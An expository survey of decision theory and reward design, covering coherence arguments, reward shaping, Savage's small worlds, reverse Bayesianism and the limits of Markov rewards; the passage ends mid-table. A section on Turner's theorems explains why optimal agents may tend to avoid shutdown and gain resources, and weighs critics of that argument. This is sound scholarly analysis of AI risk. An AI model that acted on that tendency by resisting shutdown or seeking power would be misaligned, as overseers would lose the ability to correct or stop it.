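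$$u_\pi(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ picks,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\pi$ gets a utility of 1 however the environment responds. No history is worth more than 1, so no other policy can do better. The expected utility of any policy is the probability that it never departs from $\pi$, so a policy with any chance of departing does worse. Every policy of the same kind as $\pi$ is therefore optimal for some utility function over histories.

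Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, uses a version of this construction that awards a utility of 1 at each step. His examples include a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with "A", and an agent that follows a table of randomly generated actions. All three maximise expected utility and nobody can money-pump them, yet none of them seems to be trying to achieve anything.

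Shah disputes an argument that superintelligent AI would be dangerous. According to the argument, such a system would not make mistakes that people could notice and exploit, so it would look to us like an expected utility maximiser, and a maximiser whose utility function is even slightly wrong could cause a catastrophe. Shah accepts that the system would look like a maximiser but denies that this shows it would be dangerous, because every policy looks like one. He also argues that some slight errors do little harm. For example, if a function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to others, and mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe, the only harm from the mistake is a stubbed toe. He thinks the worry applies to a much narrower class of functions, those that get some high-level concept wrong, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality.

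This does not make the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem empty, because someone who already has probabilities and preferences can still use it to decide how to act. But in a deterministic world there are no lotteries to test it on. We only see the agent choose one history over others, and any record of such choices fits a ranking that puts the chosen histories on top. Shah adds that the theorem is more informative when the outcomes are *world states*, snapshots of the world at one time, but he sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility function will be over snapshots.

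The function $u_\pi$ also can't help us predict what the agent will do, because to write it down we must already know what $\pi$ does after every history. A utility function that a programmer writes out has to be fairly short, and Shah expects most short ones to produce goal-directed behaviour, so his argument gives little comfort about systems built to maximise an explicit objective. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker form of the original argument, in which an agent that already pursues some goals inconsistently has a reason to become more consistent, and so more goal-directed. This weaker argument doesn't apply to the twitching robot, which has no such goals to start from.

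### What utility can depend on

A utility function's *domain* is the set of things it assigns numbers to. Several domains lie between a snapshot of the world and a full history, and the table applies four of them to the robot and the vase. Each domain allows some goals and forces the agent to value certain different situations equally.

| Utility depends on | A goal it can express | Two situations it must value equally |
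|---|---|---|
| Environment states | an intact vase in the hall | the original vase, and a perfect copy that replaced it yesterday |
| Observations | a camera image of an intact vase | a real vase, and a photograph of one in front of the lens |
| Actions | always moving slowly | a slow trip that spares the vase, and a slow trip that breaks it |
| Internal states | high confidence that the vase is intact | a correct belief, and an equally confident mistake |

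A utility function can also depend on a combination of these. For a system that answers questions, utility must depend on both its action and the question held in its internal state, because no answer is good for all questions. For the twitching robot, utility need only depend on actions. For Sen's dinner guest, it must depend on more than the final state of her plate, unless the state also records what was in the basket.

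That last condition matters because a state can include a record of the past. If each state contains the complete history up to that point, every utility function over histories is also a utility function over states, and the construction with $u_\pi$ works again. A rule that utility must depend on states therefore restricts an agent only if we also fix what the states may contain, and we need to know what the agent is for to decide that. This is Broome's problem again, with states in place of outcomes. Even with fixed states, step-by-step rewards may not be able to represent every preference, since Abel and Ho report that some ways of dividing policies into good and bad match no Markov reward function.

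### Working back from behaviour to reward

The construction gives every policy at least one utility function, but in practice the difficulty is usually that there are too many. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the task of finding a reward function from an agent's behaviour, for example to learn what a skilled driver is aiming at. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) points out that a reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes every policy optimal. The paper characterises all the rewards that would make an observed policy optimal, then adds rules for choosing among them, such as preferring rewards under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin. The behaviour alone doesn't favour the chosen reward over the others that fit.

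Many less trivial rewards also produce identical behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied *potential-based shaping*, which takes any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ as follows:

$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a whole run, the extra terms add up to

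$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big) + \ldots = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. This requires bounded potentials and $\gamma$ below 1, though for tasks that end, $\gamma$ can be 1 if the final potential is 0. Only the starting state's potential remains, and the agent cannot change where it started, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any added reward not of this form changes the optimal policy in some environment.

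The parcel robot, for example, earns −1 per step, so it scores −4 on the direct route and −6 on the detour. Let the potential of each position be minus the number of steps still needed to reach the destination, so it is −4 at the start and 0 at the end. When the change in potential is added to the reward, a step closer earns −1 + 1 = 0 and a step away earns −1 − 1 = −2. The direct route has four steps closer and now scores 0. The detour has five steps closer and one step away, and now scores −2. Both scores have risen by 4, so someone watching the robot could not tell whether it loses one point for every step or two points only for steps away from the destination.

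Abel and Ho compare rewards to language. "Rex chased the neighbor's cat" and "The neighbor's cat was chased by Rex" mean the same thing in different forms, and in their view so do two reward functions that refer to the same preferences. On this view the robot's two rewards express the same goal, and an observer who can't tell them apart isn't missing any information about that goal.

Other ambiguities do matter. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) identifies which reward functions remain possible even with unlimited data of several kinds, including expert demonstrations and comparisons between courses of events. It then examines which differences between these functions affect the task the reward is meant for. This applies the test for harmless loss to a map from reward functions to data.

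Suppose pulling a lever opens door A or door B with equal probability. One reward function gives 10 for door A and 0 for door B, and another gives 5 for either. Both give the lever an expected reward of 5, so an agent with either reward function will pull it if the alternative is a safe 4 points, and we can't tell which one it has however long we watch. If someone then rewires the lever so that it always opens door B, the first agent should take the 4 points, while the second should keep pulling. A reward learned before the change can therefore be good enough for the old lever but wrong for the new one. Shaping doesn't create this risk, because its terms cancel however the environment works.

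### When more options look better

Researchers who worry about advanced AI often argue that agents with very different goals would take the same intermediate steps, such as avoiding shutdown and gaining resources, because these steps help with almost any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) turned part of this argument into a theorem about Markov decision processes. It defines power roughly as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

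A robot is at a junction. If it turns left, it is locked in one room permanently. If it turns right, it reaches a panel with three buttons, each of which sends it permanently to a different room. Its reward depends only on the room where it ends up. If the four rooms' rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and each room is equally likely to have the highest reward. Three of the four rooms are on the right, so turning right is optimal with probability ¾.

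The count also works without probabilities. Any four different numbers can be assigned to the rooms in 24 ways. The highest number goes to the left-hand room in 6 of these and to a right-hand room in the other 18. The theorem generalises this count to agents that give enough weight to the distant future. If the long-run possibilities after one action include a matching copy of those after another, then at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function over states favour the action with more possibilities. Shutdown resembles the locked room because it leaves the agent in one state for good. When staying on leaves several such end states open, the optimal policy therefore avoids shutdown for most rearrangements.

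The result changes if we assign utility to whole histories instead of final states. Suppose the locked room also has three buttons that aren't connected to anything. The left turn still leads to one final state, but it now leads to three histories of actions and observations, because pressing each button is a different action. The right turn also leads to three histories. If we draw a utility independently for each of the six histories, the best one is as likely to be on the left as on the right. The probability of turning right falls from ¾ to ½, although the building's exits haven't changed.

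Turner (2021) made the general point in *Seeking Power is Convergently Instrumental in a Broad Class of Environments* that, for utility functions over action–observation histories, the tendency to keep options open disappears unless we assume more about which functions are likely. In a deterministic environment with $k$ actions always available, either turn leaves $k^n$ possible histories when $n$ steps remain, so neither has an advantage. The best policy for a randomly drawn function would look like random twitching. The tendency returns if utility depends on observations but not on actions. In the locked room every button leads to the same view, so the left turn again has one observation history against three on the right, and the probability that turning right is best goes back to ¾.

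The result for action–observation histories also depends on when we say a history ends. It assumes that the trapped robot is still acting when it presses dead buttons. If we instead treat the robot as switched off when the door locks, it takes no further actions, so the left turn leads to a single history and we get ¾ again. Both conventions are consistent with the mathematics, but the choice between them is important for questions about shutdown.

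Designers don't draw an agent's goal at random, so critics of these arguments question what a count of possible goals can tell us about actual ones. The count treats all the rooms alike, but designers favour some over others. Suppose they favour the left-hand room, so that its reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, while the rewards of the other three range only from 0 to 1. The left-hand room is then best with probability ½ + ½ × ¼ = ⅝, because it is certain to be best when its reward is above 1 and has a one-in-four chance otherwise. Most goals drawn this way therefore favour the locked door. The theorem also concerns optimal policies, and training may produce a policy that isn't optimal for any simple reward.

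The same objection applies to the reassuring result. A random utility function over full histories is a huge table with no pattern, which no one could write down or would want to. Developers mostly want something to be true of the world, such as a parcel being on a doorstep, and the state-based count is a better guide to such goals. Even for these goals, the count may not justify much alarm. In *Instrumental Divergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) allowed desires to be random and found a bias towards choices that leave more choices open later. He judged that the biases he found give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligent machines would probably cause a catastrophe.

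## What does a list of possible states, acts and outcomes leave out?

Maurice's two ways of staying at home showed that a list of outcomes can be too coarse. A person facing uncertainty also needs a list of the ways the world might be, and that list can be too coarse as well. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries come with known probabilities, but someone wondering whether an egg is rotten doesn't know the probability that it is. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Leonard Savage (1972) showed how to derive both probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences.

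### Probabilities from bets

Savage's framework consists of states, consequences and acts. A *state* is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, and a set of states is an *event*. A *consequence* is anything that may happen to the person choosing. An *act* is a function $f$ from states to consequences, so $f(s)$ is what the person gets from the act if $s$ is the true state. Two acts with the same consequences in every state count as the same act.

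Suppose someone has a brown egg and a white egg. We ask her to pick one and offer her a dollar if it turns out to be good. We also promise to replace both eggs with good ones whatever happens. If she picks the brown egg, Savage concludes that she thinks it is more likely to be good than the white one. One of his postulates requires her to make the same choice whatever the prize, so her bets rank events by how probable she thinks they are.

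To turn the ranking into numbers, he assumes that we can divide the world into events as improbable as we like. Ten tosses of a fair coin, for example, have 1,024 equally probable results. Suppose she would rather bet that the brown egg is good than bet on any 900 of these results, but would rather bet on any 901 of them than on the egg. Her probability that the egg is good then lies between 900/1,024 and 901/1,024, and more tosses would narrow this range.

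Once events have probabilities, each act is a lottery over consequences, and utilities follow much as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof. The ranking of acts must be complete and transitive. It must also obey the *sure-thing principle*, which says that if two acts have the same consequences in some states, those states make no difference to which act is better. This does the work of independence, and the Allais choices violate it. If the preferences satisfy all seven of Savage's postulates, the person ranks acts by

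$$EU(f) = \sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s)),$$

at least when there are finitely many states to add up.

### The sixth egg

In Savage's best-known example, you have five good eggs in a bowl for an omelette and must decide what to do with a sixth that may be rotten. The table uses his acts and consequences with invented numbers.

| | Good egg (80%) | Rotten egg (20%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette: 10 | no omelette: 0 | 8.0 |
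| Break it into a saucer first | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash: 9 | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash: 7 | 8.6 |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, good egg wasted: 7 | five-egg omelette: 8 | 7.2 |

The saucer is the best choice according to the table, but the table leaves out what you would eat if the omelette were ruined. Suppose there is a 75% chance of bread in the house, whether or not the egg is rotten, and that toast has a utility of 6. "Rotten egg" then splits into two states, one with bread (15%) and one without (5%). Breaking the egg into the bowl now has an expected utility of 8 + 0.15 × 6 + 0.05 × 0 = 8.9. The other acts never lead to toast, so their scores stay the same and the bowl becomes the best choice.

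The coarse table was wrong because it listed "no omelette" as 0, the value of going hungry. With the average value of a ruined omelette, 0.75 × 6 = 4.5, it would also have given 8.9. Leaving bread off the list of states is therefore harmless if the utilities already allow for it. But working out the average requires thinking about bread, which the short list was meant to avoid. *Decision Theory, Lecture 1*, lecture notes that use the same example, mentions other omissions, such as which restaurants are open and whether your roommate is in a bad mood.

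### Small worlds

Savage calls a simplified list of states a *small world* and the full list the *grand world*. A small world merges states without dropping any, so it is an abstraction. If each of a dozen eggs may be good or rotten, there are 4,096 states. A small world that describes only whether the one brown egg in the dozen is good or rotten has two states, each of which merges 2,048 of the original states.

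According to Savage, using the larger of two worlds does no harm in principle. But in the largest world, a person would have to choose a single plan for the rest of their life, covering every contingency. Savage associates this ideal with the proverb "Look before you leap", and calls it "utterly ridiculous" when carried to its extreme, because people can't even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. He therefore applies the theory to worlds small enough for a person to look ahead. He can't give a general rule for choosing such a world, and thinks the choice may depend on judgement and experience.

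Simplifying the states also changes what a consequence is. Savage imagines a man called Jones who is choosing between a sedan, a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. Each option has a certain consequence in the small world, but that consequence is an act in the grand world, because its results depend on things the small world omits. The convertible is fragile and is worth having only if Jones gets his holiday somewhere warm, and the money would matter more if someone in his family fell ill.

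This can distort the probabilities. Suppose rain has a probability of ½, and that a voucher for a taxi home is worth 2 if it rains and 1 if it doesn't, or 1.5 on average. A bet that pays a voucher if it rains has an expected utility of ½ × 2 = 1. So does a bet that pays a voucher with probability ⅔ on the draw of a numbered ticket, since ⅔ × 1.5 = 1. The person is indifferent between the two bets, so Savage's method gives rain a probability of ⅔. In general, if the bets pay a prize $h$ instead of a worse prize $g$, the small world gives an event $B$ the probability

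$$Q(B) = P(B)\,\frac{E(h - g \mid B)}{E(h - g)},$$

where $P$ and $E$ are the probability and expected utility in the grand world.

Savage calls a small world of this kind a *pseudo-microcosm*. It satisfies all his postulates, so the person's choices within it don't reveal the error. He proved that its utilities still agree with those of the grand world even when its probabilities don't. The probabilities agree only if the advantage of one prize over another has the same expected value whichever small-world event occurs. A lottery plausibly meets this condition, because the numbers on the winning tickets make no difference to what a thousand dollars is worth. For other cases, Savage admitted he had no way to check the condition without taking the grand world "much too seriously". He thought the danger was remote but still a reason for caution.

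The statistician Glenn Shafer argued in 1986 that people often have no ready-made preferences to test against the theory. They construct their preferences, their probabilities and the small world itself as they think a problem through. On this view there may be no grand-world probability to compare with the ⅔, but a person still has to defend their choice of small world. The philosopher James Joyce keeps the grand world as a standard. He holds, roughly, that a small-world choice is reasonable if the person has good grounds to think they would choose the same way after considering everything relevant. This is the test for harmless loss, but the person can only estimate the answer, because nobody can work through the grand world.

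Ken Binmore puts more weight on Savage's own restriction of his theory to small worlds. *Making decisions in large worlds* defines a small world as one in which it is always feasible to think through the consequences of an act before choosing it, and a large world as one in which this is sometimes infeasible. A large world can still have completely definite rules, as chess and backgammon do. Binmore concludes that rational decisions in large worlds need something beyond Savage's kind of theory.

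### Separating belief from taste

Savage ranks consequences by comparing *constant acts*, which have the same consequence in every state. In his own example, someone going on a picnic can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but not both. If owning each item is a consequence, her preference between them depends on whether the picnic is near water, and one of Savage's postulates forbids preferences between consequences from depending on the state. He therefore describes the consequences more fully, for instance as "a refreshing swim with friends". But fuller descriptions make some constant acts impossible. One would have to provide a refreshing swim even where there is no water for miles.

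The postulate requires only that the order of consequences be the same in every state, so the gaps between them can vary. The taxi voucher satisfies it, because a voucher is better than nothing in any weather. To infer a person's probabilities from their bets, we must also assume *state-independent utility*, which means that a consequence has the same utility in every state.

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 how much depends on this assumption. Take two states, and let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the utilities of what an act yields in each. Someone who gives each state a probability of ½ ranks acts by $\frac{1}{2}u_1 + \frac{1}{2}u_2$. Someone else gives the states probabilities of ⅓ and ⅔, but cares twice as much about what happens in the first. That person ranks acts by

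$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2u_1) + \tfrac{2}{3}u_2 = \tfrac{4}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}u_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}u_2\right).$$

The second total is always 4/3 of the first, so the two people make the same choices among all acts. Only the product of probability and utility in each state affects choice. We can therefore replace the probabilities $p(s)$ with any others $q(s)$ that are positive in the same states, without changing any choice, if we multiply the utilities in each state by $p(s)/q(s)$. Savage's theorem picks out one set of probabilities only because it considers representations in which each outcome has the same utility in every state. The person's preferences don't show that these probabilities match what the person believes.

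A homeowner who pays a high price for flood insurance may think a flood is likely, or she may think money would be especially useful after one. An insurer who only wants to know which policies she will buy doesn't need to know which explanation is right, but a neighbour who wants to know how likely a flood is does, and might ask her. Savage disliked relying on answers to introspective questions, and wanted to determine what a person prefers from their decisions instead.

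### Jeffrey's alternative

Richard Jeffrey published a rival theory in 1965 that has no separate lists of states, acts and consequences. All three are propositions, such as "I break the egg into the bowl" and "there is bread in the house". Each proposition with a positive probability also has a desirability $d$. If we divide a proposition $X$ into mutually exclusive cases $X_1, \ldots, X_n$, then

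$$d(X) = \sum_i P(X_i \mid X)\, d(X_i).$$

This makes the result *partition invariant*, meaning it is the same however we divide $X$ up. In the omelette example, the desirability of ruining the omelette must be 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 0 = 4.5. Breaking the egg into the bowl then has a desirability of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 8.9, the same as with the longer list. The theory also doesn't need constant acts, so nobody has to rank impossible combinations such as swimming where there is no water. But partition invariance only requires coarse and fine descriptions to agree, so a cook who never thinks of bread may still give a ruined omelette a desirability of 0.

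One drawback of Jeffrey's theory is that it weights each case by its probability *given the act*, so it treats an act as good if learning that you will do it would be good news. Suppose that people who visit a doctor are more often seriously ill than people who don't. Learning that you will visit one is then bad news, even if the visit can only help. Defenders reply that someone who already knows their own symptoms learns nothing more about their health from deciding to go. Causal decision theorists instead weight outcomes by what the act would bring about, and Joyce developed a causal theory that, like Jeffrey's, is partition invariant.

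The theory also fails, in general, to fix a person's probabilities. Set the scale so that a proposition certain to be true has a desirability of 0, and suppose that all desirabilities lie between −1 and 1. For each fully described possibility $w$, define

$$P'(w) = P(w)\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}d(w)\right), \qquad d'(w) = \frac{d(w)}{1 + \frac{1}{2}d(w)}.$$

The new probabilities still add up to 1, because the average desirability is 0. The averaging rule then gives $d'(X) = d(X)/(1 + \frac{1}{2}d(X))$ for every proposition $X$, which rises whenever $d(X)$ does, so every preference stays the same. For example, a fair coin with heads worth 1 and tails worth −1 becomes a coin with a ¾ chance of heads, worth ⅔, and a ¼ chance of tails, worth −2. Preferences fix the probabilities only if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit, because otherwise such a change is always possible. Savage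 avoids this problem by assuming state-independent utility.

### Possibilities missing from the list

A small world merges possibilities, but each one still belongs to some state on the list. With *unawareness*, a possibility is missing from the list because the person has never thought of it. Ordinary Bayesian updating can't add a new state or raise a probability of zero, because it only rules out states as evidence arrives and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

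*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) models how a list of states grows. It defines a state as an assignment of one consequence to each available act. With $m$ acts and $n$ consequences there are $n^m$ conceivable states, so two acts and two consequences give four. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine, while discovering a third act raises it to eight. A person may also discover a link between a known act and a known consequence. For example, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, without knowing that mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the water.

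Their rule is that a discovery leaves the ratios between the old probabilities unchanged. They mention Columbus, who could not have listed an unknown continent among the possible results of his voyage. Imagine another captain who is thinking of sailing west and has this one act available. He gives reaching India a probability of 0.5, turning back 0.3 and sinking 0.2. He then hears that he might instead land on a new continent, and gives this a probability of 0.5. The old states now share the remaining 0.5 in the same ratio of 5 to 3 to 2:

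| | India | Turn back | Sink | New continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | not on the list |
| After | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The rule is called "reverse Bayesianism" because ordinary updating reverses the change. If the captain later learns that he won't land on the continent, he divides each of the other probabilities by 0.5 and recovers the originals.

A new act splits the old states instead. If the captain learns that he could also sail around Africa, "reach India by sailing west" divides into several states, one for each possible result of the African route. Their probabilities add up to that of the original state. Karni and Vierø note that a rival theory by David Ahn and Haluk Ergin lets the total change when someone describes an event in more detail. That theory may better describe people who find a danger more probable after listing the forms it could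 take.

The main objection to reverse Bayesianism is that a discovery can be evidence about the old possibilities. If the new continent lies across the route to India, the captain should take most of its probability from reaching India and little from turning back or sinking. In the extreme case, these three probabilities become 0, 0.3 and 0.2, and no longer keep their old ratios. The philosophers Anna Mahtani, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have raised objections of this kind. A defender can say that the captain has learned two things, that the continent is possible and where it lies, and that the rule covers only the first. This defence saves the rule but limits its use, because news of a possibility often comes with information about how it bears on the others.

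The rule also gives no probability for the discovery itself, so the captain had to get his 0.5 from somewhere else. With several acts, he would also have to divide that probability among several new states. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) shows that if the results of different acts are statistically independent, knowing how likely each act is to have the new consequence is enough to do this. Independence is plausible for groundwater contamination from fracking and explosions from importing liquefied gas. It fails for catching HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex, because both risks depend on how common the virus is.

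The evidence on whether people follow the rule is limited. Chakravarty and colleagues cite an experiment whose results are consistent with the rule. They also cite a criticism by Christopher Chambers and Takashi Hayashi, who showed that when the discovery is a new consequence, the model makes no distinctive predictions about choices among the acts actually available.

A captain who suspects that his list is incomplete can prepare for surprises without knowing what they are, for example by taking extra supplies. Karni and Vierø (2014) extend their theory to people like him. They use choices of this kind to derive a probability of discovering some unknown consequence, and a utility for consequences that the person can't yet imagine and that may not exist.

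## Which goals can a reward function not express?

Savage's theory describes a single choice, but a reinforcement learning agent chooses at every step, and its designer usually has to express the goal as a reward for each step. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* of 2004 is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives over time. If he is right, a good enough reward maximiser could pursue any goal, provided someone finds the right rewards.

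The reward hypothesis is easy to satisfy if rewards can depend on the whole history. Suppose a utility function $u$ ranks histories, and write $h \cdot t$ for history $h$ followed by step $t$. If the reward for each step is the change in utility, $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$, the rewards add up to the utility of the full history, apart from a constant. Bowling, Martin and colleagues note in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023) that this works for any preferences that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. But it generally requires remembering the whole history, and most algorithms assume Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step.

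### Two doors

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it through rewards to a learning agent, Bob. They consider three forms the task could take:

- **A set of acceptable policies.** All acceptable policies must have the same expected return from the starting state, and all others must have a lower one.
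- **An ordering of policies.** Alice may rank some policies as excellent, some as good and some as bad, and their expected returns must follow her ranking.
- **An ordering of trajectories.** A trajectory is a run of states and actions of a fixed length. For example, Alice may want Bob to reach a goal safely within thirty steps, or else a subgoal within twenty.

The policies here are deterministic and choose each action from the current state alone. Abel and colleagues proved that, for each form, no Markov reward function captures certain tasks in certain environments. One small example, retold here with painted doors, is enough to prove this for all three forms.

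A robot moves back and forth between two doors and repaints each one red or blue whenever it gets there. The owner doesn't mind which door is which colour, as long as they differ. There are four policies, of which red–blue and blue–red are acceptable, while red–red and blue–blue are not. Let $r_1(c)$ and $r_2(c)$ be the rewards for painting door 1 and door 2 in colour $c$. If the robot starts at door 1 and always paints door 1 in colour $c$ and door 2 in colour $d$, its return is

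$$G(c, d) = \frac{r_1(c) + \gamma\, r_2(d)}{1 - \gamma^2}.$$

It follows that

$$G(\text{red}, \text{blue}) + G(\text{blue}, \text{red}) = G(\text{red}, \text{red}) + G(\text{blue}, \text{blue}),$$

because each side contains the same four rewards with the same weights. Now suppose both acceptable policies are optimal, with a return of $g$. The other two returns add up to $2g$ and neither is above $g$, so both must equal $g$. All four policies are therefore optimal. Abel and colleagues add that no other discount factor would help, and neither would changing where the actions lead.

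They also consider a looser standard, under which acceptable policies may have different returns as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable one. No reward function meets this standard for the doors either, because the returns of the two acceptable policies have the same sum as those of the two unacceptable ones, so they can't both be higher. The looser standard does help if the owner objects only to blue–blue. Under the strict standard, any reward that made the other three policies equally good would make blue–blue just as good. Under the looser one, a reward of 1 for red and 0 for blue works because it gives blue–blue the lowest return.

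A designer who only wants an acceptable result can choose one arrangement and reward red on door 1 and blue on door 2. The robot then does what the owner wants, but the reward does not record why this arrangement is good. If red paint stops sticking to door 1, the robot paints both doors blue, though the owner would now want door 2 to be red.

A reward function also cannot make one policy better than another if the two differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. This failure is less worrying. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assumption, because the two policies lead to the same histories.

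### How often does no reward fit?

Abel and colleagues use linear programming, a standard method for solving linear inequalities, to find a suitable reward function for a task or show that none exists. This works because a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards for each state and action, where each weight is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. Requiring one policy to be better than another therefore sets a linear inequality on the rewards. The time this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If the rewards may take only a few values, such as 0 and 1, a version of the problem becomes NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known for solving it in general.

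They used the algorithm to test random tasks in small environments. Each task was a set of acceptable policies, and they drew 200 for each setting. The standard environment had four states, three actions, random transitions and a discount factor of 0.95. It had 81 possible deterministic policies, and usually two were acceptable. They varied the numbers of states, actions and acceptable policies, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, and how much the acceptable policies differed.

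In nearly all settings, some tasks had no Markov reward function. Fewer tasks were expressible when the number of acceptable policies was larger or when those policies were less alike. More were expressible under the looser standard. Abel and colleagues warn that these trends may depend on the environments they chose. Random tasks also differ from most requests people make, since few people would accept two unrelated policies and reject everything in between.

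But some simple requests do have this structure. One of their examples is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, where the state is the robot's position. Suppose always going north is optimal wherever the robot starts, and so is always going south, east or west. Then every direction must be optimal in every cell, so zigzagging is optimal too.

In a second experiment, a learning program had to cross a 4 × 3 grid containing a wall, a goal and a fire. Its moves slipped sideways with a probability of 0.35. Only two policies were acceptable, both very cautious. Next to the fire, they choose a safe sideways move and rely on slips to make progress. The program trained for 250 episodes of ten steps in each of 50 runs. With a reward function designed by the algorithm, it quickly learned an acceptable policy. With the usual rewards of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned more slowly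 and on average ended slightly short of a perfect match with an acceptable policy. The comparison favours the designed reward because it contains much more information about the policies Alice wants. Abel and colleagues note that the two rewards express different objectives and that neither is necessarily better.

A goal may also need different reward functions in different environments. Suppose Alice wants a robot to press button 1 in the left room and button 2 in the right room. In one building, button 1 keeps the robot where it is and button 2 moves it to the other room. In another building, the buttons are swapped. If rewards depend only on the room, the left room must give the higher reward in the first building and the right room must give it in the second, so no single reward function works in both.

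### What a Markov reward assumes

The preferences that a Markov reward can express have an exact description. Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are histories. Let $t$ be a *transition*, consisting of one observation and one action, and let $t \cdot A$ be the lottery $A$ with $t$ added to the start of every history. To the four classical axioms they add *temporal γ-indifference*. It requires each transition to have a discount factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries $A$ and $B$,

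$$w\,(t \cdot A) + (1-w)\,B \;\sim\; w\,(t \cdot B) + (1-w)\,A, \qquad \text{where } w = \frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}.$$

In words, putting $t$ before any two futures multiplies the difference in their values by $\gamma(t)$. When $\gamma(t) = 1$, all the weights are ½. Suppose a coin decides whether you go on a wonderful holiday or a dull one, and $t$ is a wait at the airport. The axiom then requires you not to care which holiday starts with the wait.

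The theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when they have a utility function $u$ with $u(\text{empty history}) = 0$ and

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

The proof is short. The four classical axioms provide a utility function, which we can shift so that the empty history gets 0. Temporal γ-indifference then becomes an equation between expected utilities, which we can rearrange as

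$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big(u(A) - u(B)\big).$$

If $B$ is the empty history, $u(B)$ is 0 and $u(t \cdot B)$ is the utility of $t$ alone, which we can call $r(t)$. This leaves the formula in the theorem. Conversely, we can recover the axiom from the formula by reversing these steps.

Applying the formula repeatedly gives $r(t_1) + \gamma(t_1)r(t_2) + \gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)r(t_3) + \ldots$, which is the usual discounted return when $\gamma$ is constant. If $\gamma(t) = 0$, rewards after $t$ don't count, as at the end of a game.

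Earlier work had prepared the way for this result. Silviu Pitis first analysed the standard objectives of reinforcement learning through decision theory in 2019. He added three axioms to the classical four, and argued that a fixed discount factor cannot capture all the preferences we might consider rational. In 2022, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh gave axioms that are necessary and sufficient for a Markov reward when preferences are over sequences of states. One of them, which they call *memoryless*, is easier to grasp than temporal γ-indifference:

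$$A \succsim B \;\Leftrightarrow\; t \cdot A \succsim t \cdot B.$$

Which of two futures is better must not depend on what has just happened. Bowling and colleagues show that, given the classical axioms, this condition is essentially their own axiom with $\gamma(t)$ allowed to exceed 1. The owner of the two doors violates the condition, because they prefer blue for door 2 after the robot paints door 1 red, but red after it paints door 1 blue.

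Letting the discount factor vary makes rewards more expressive. Suppose a gambler can never lose money, and total winnings of $G$ have a utility of $1 - e^{-G}$, so that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. If the gambler wins $x$ first and $G$ later, the utility is

$$1 - e^{-(x+G)} = (1 - e^{-x}) + e^{-x}(1 - e^{-G}).$$

This has the form $r + \gamma u$ with $\gamma = e^{-x}$, so a Markov reward can express this risk aversion if the discount factor depends on how much the gambler has just won.

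### Limits on averages

Having several objectives is not in itself a problem for the reward hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues mention a driverless taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. If the designer can say how to trade these objectives off against each other, such as how much delay a given saving in energy is worth, a weighted sum combines them into one reward.

A *constrained MDP* is harder to express in this way. The agent must maximise the expected total of one reward while keeping the expected totals of others within limits. Bowling and colleagues use an example of four abstract histories to show that such a goal can violate independence. The same can happen with the parcel robot. Suppose the direct route still takes 4 steps but breaks the vase on only 20% of trips, and the detour takes 6 steps and never breaks it. The owner wants the highest expected score with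 at most a 10% chance of a broken vase. In the last two rows of the table, there is an even chance that someone cancels the delivery before the robot leaves, which gives a score of 0.

| Plan | Expected score | Chance of a broken vase | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | −4 | 20% | no |
| Detour | −6 | 0% | yes |
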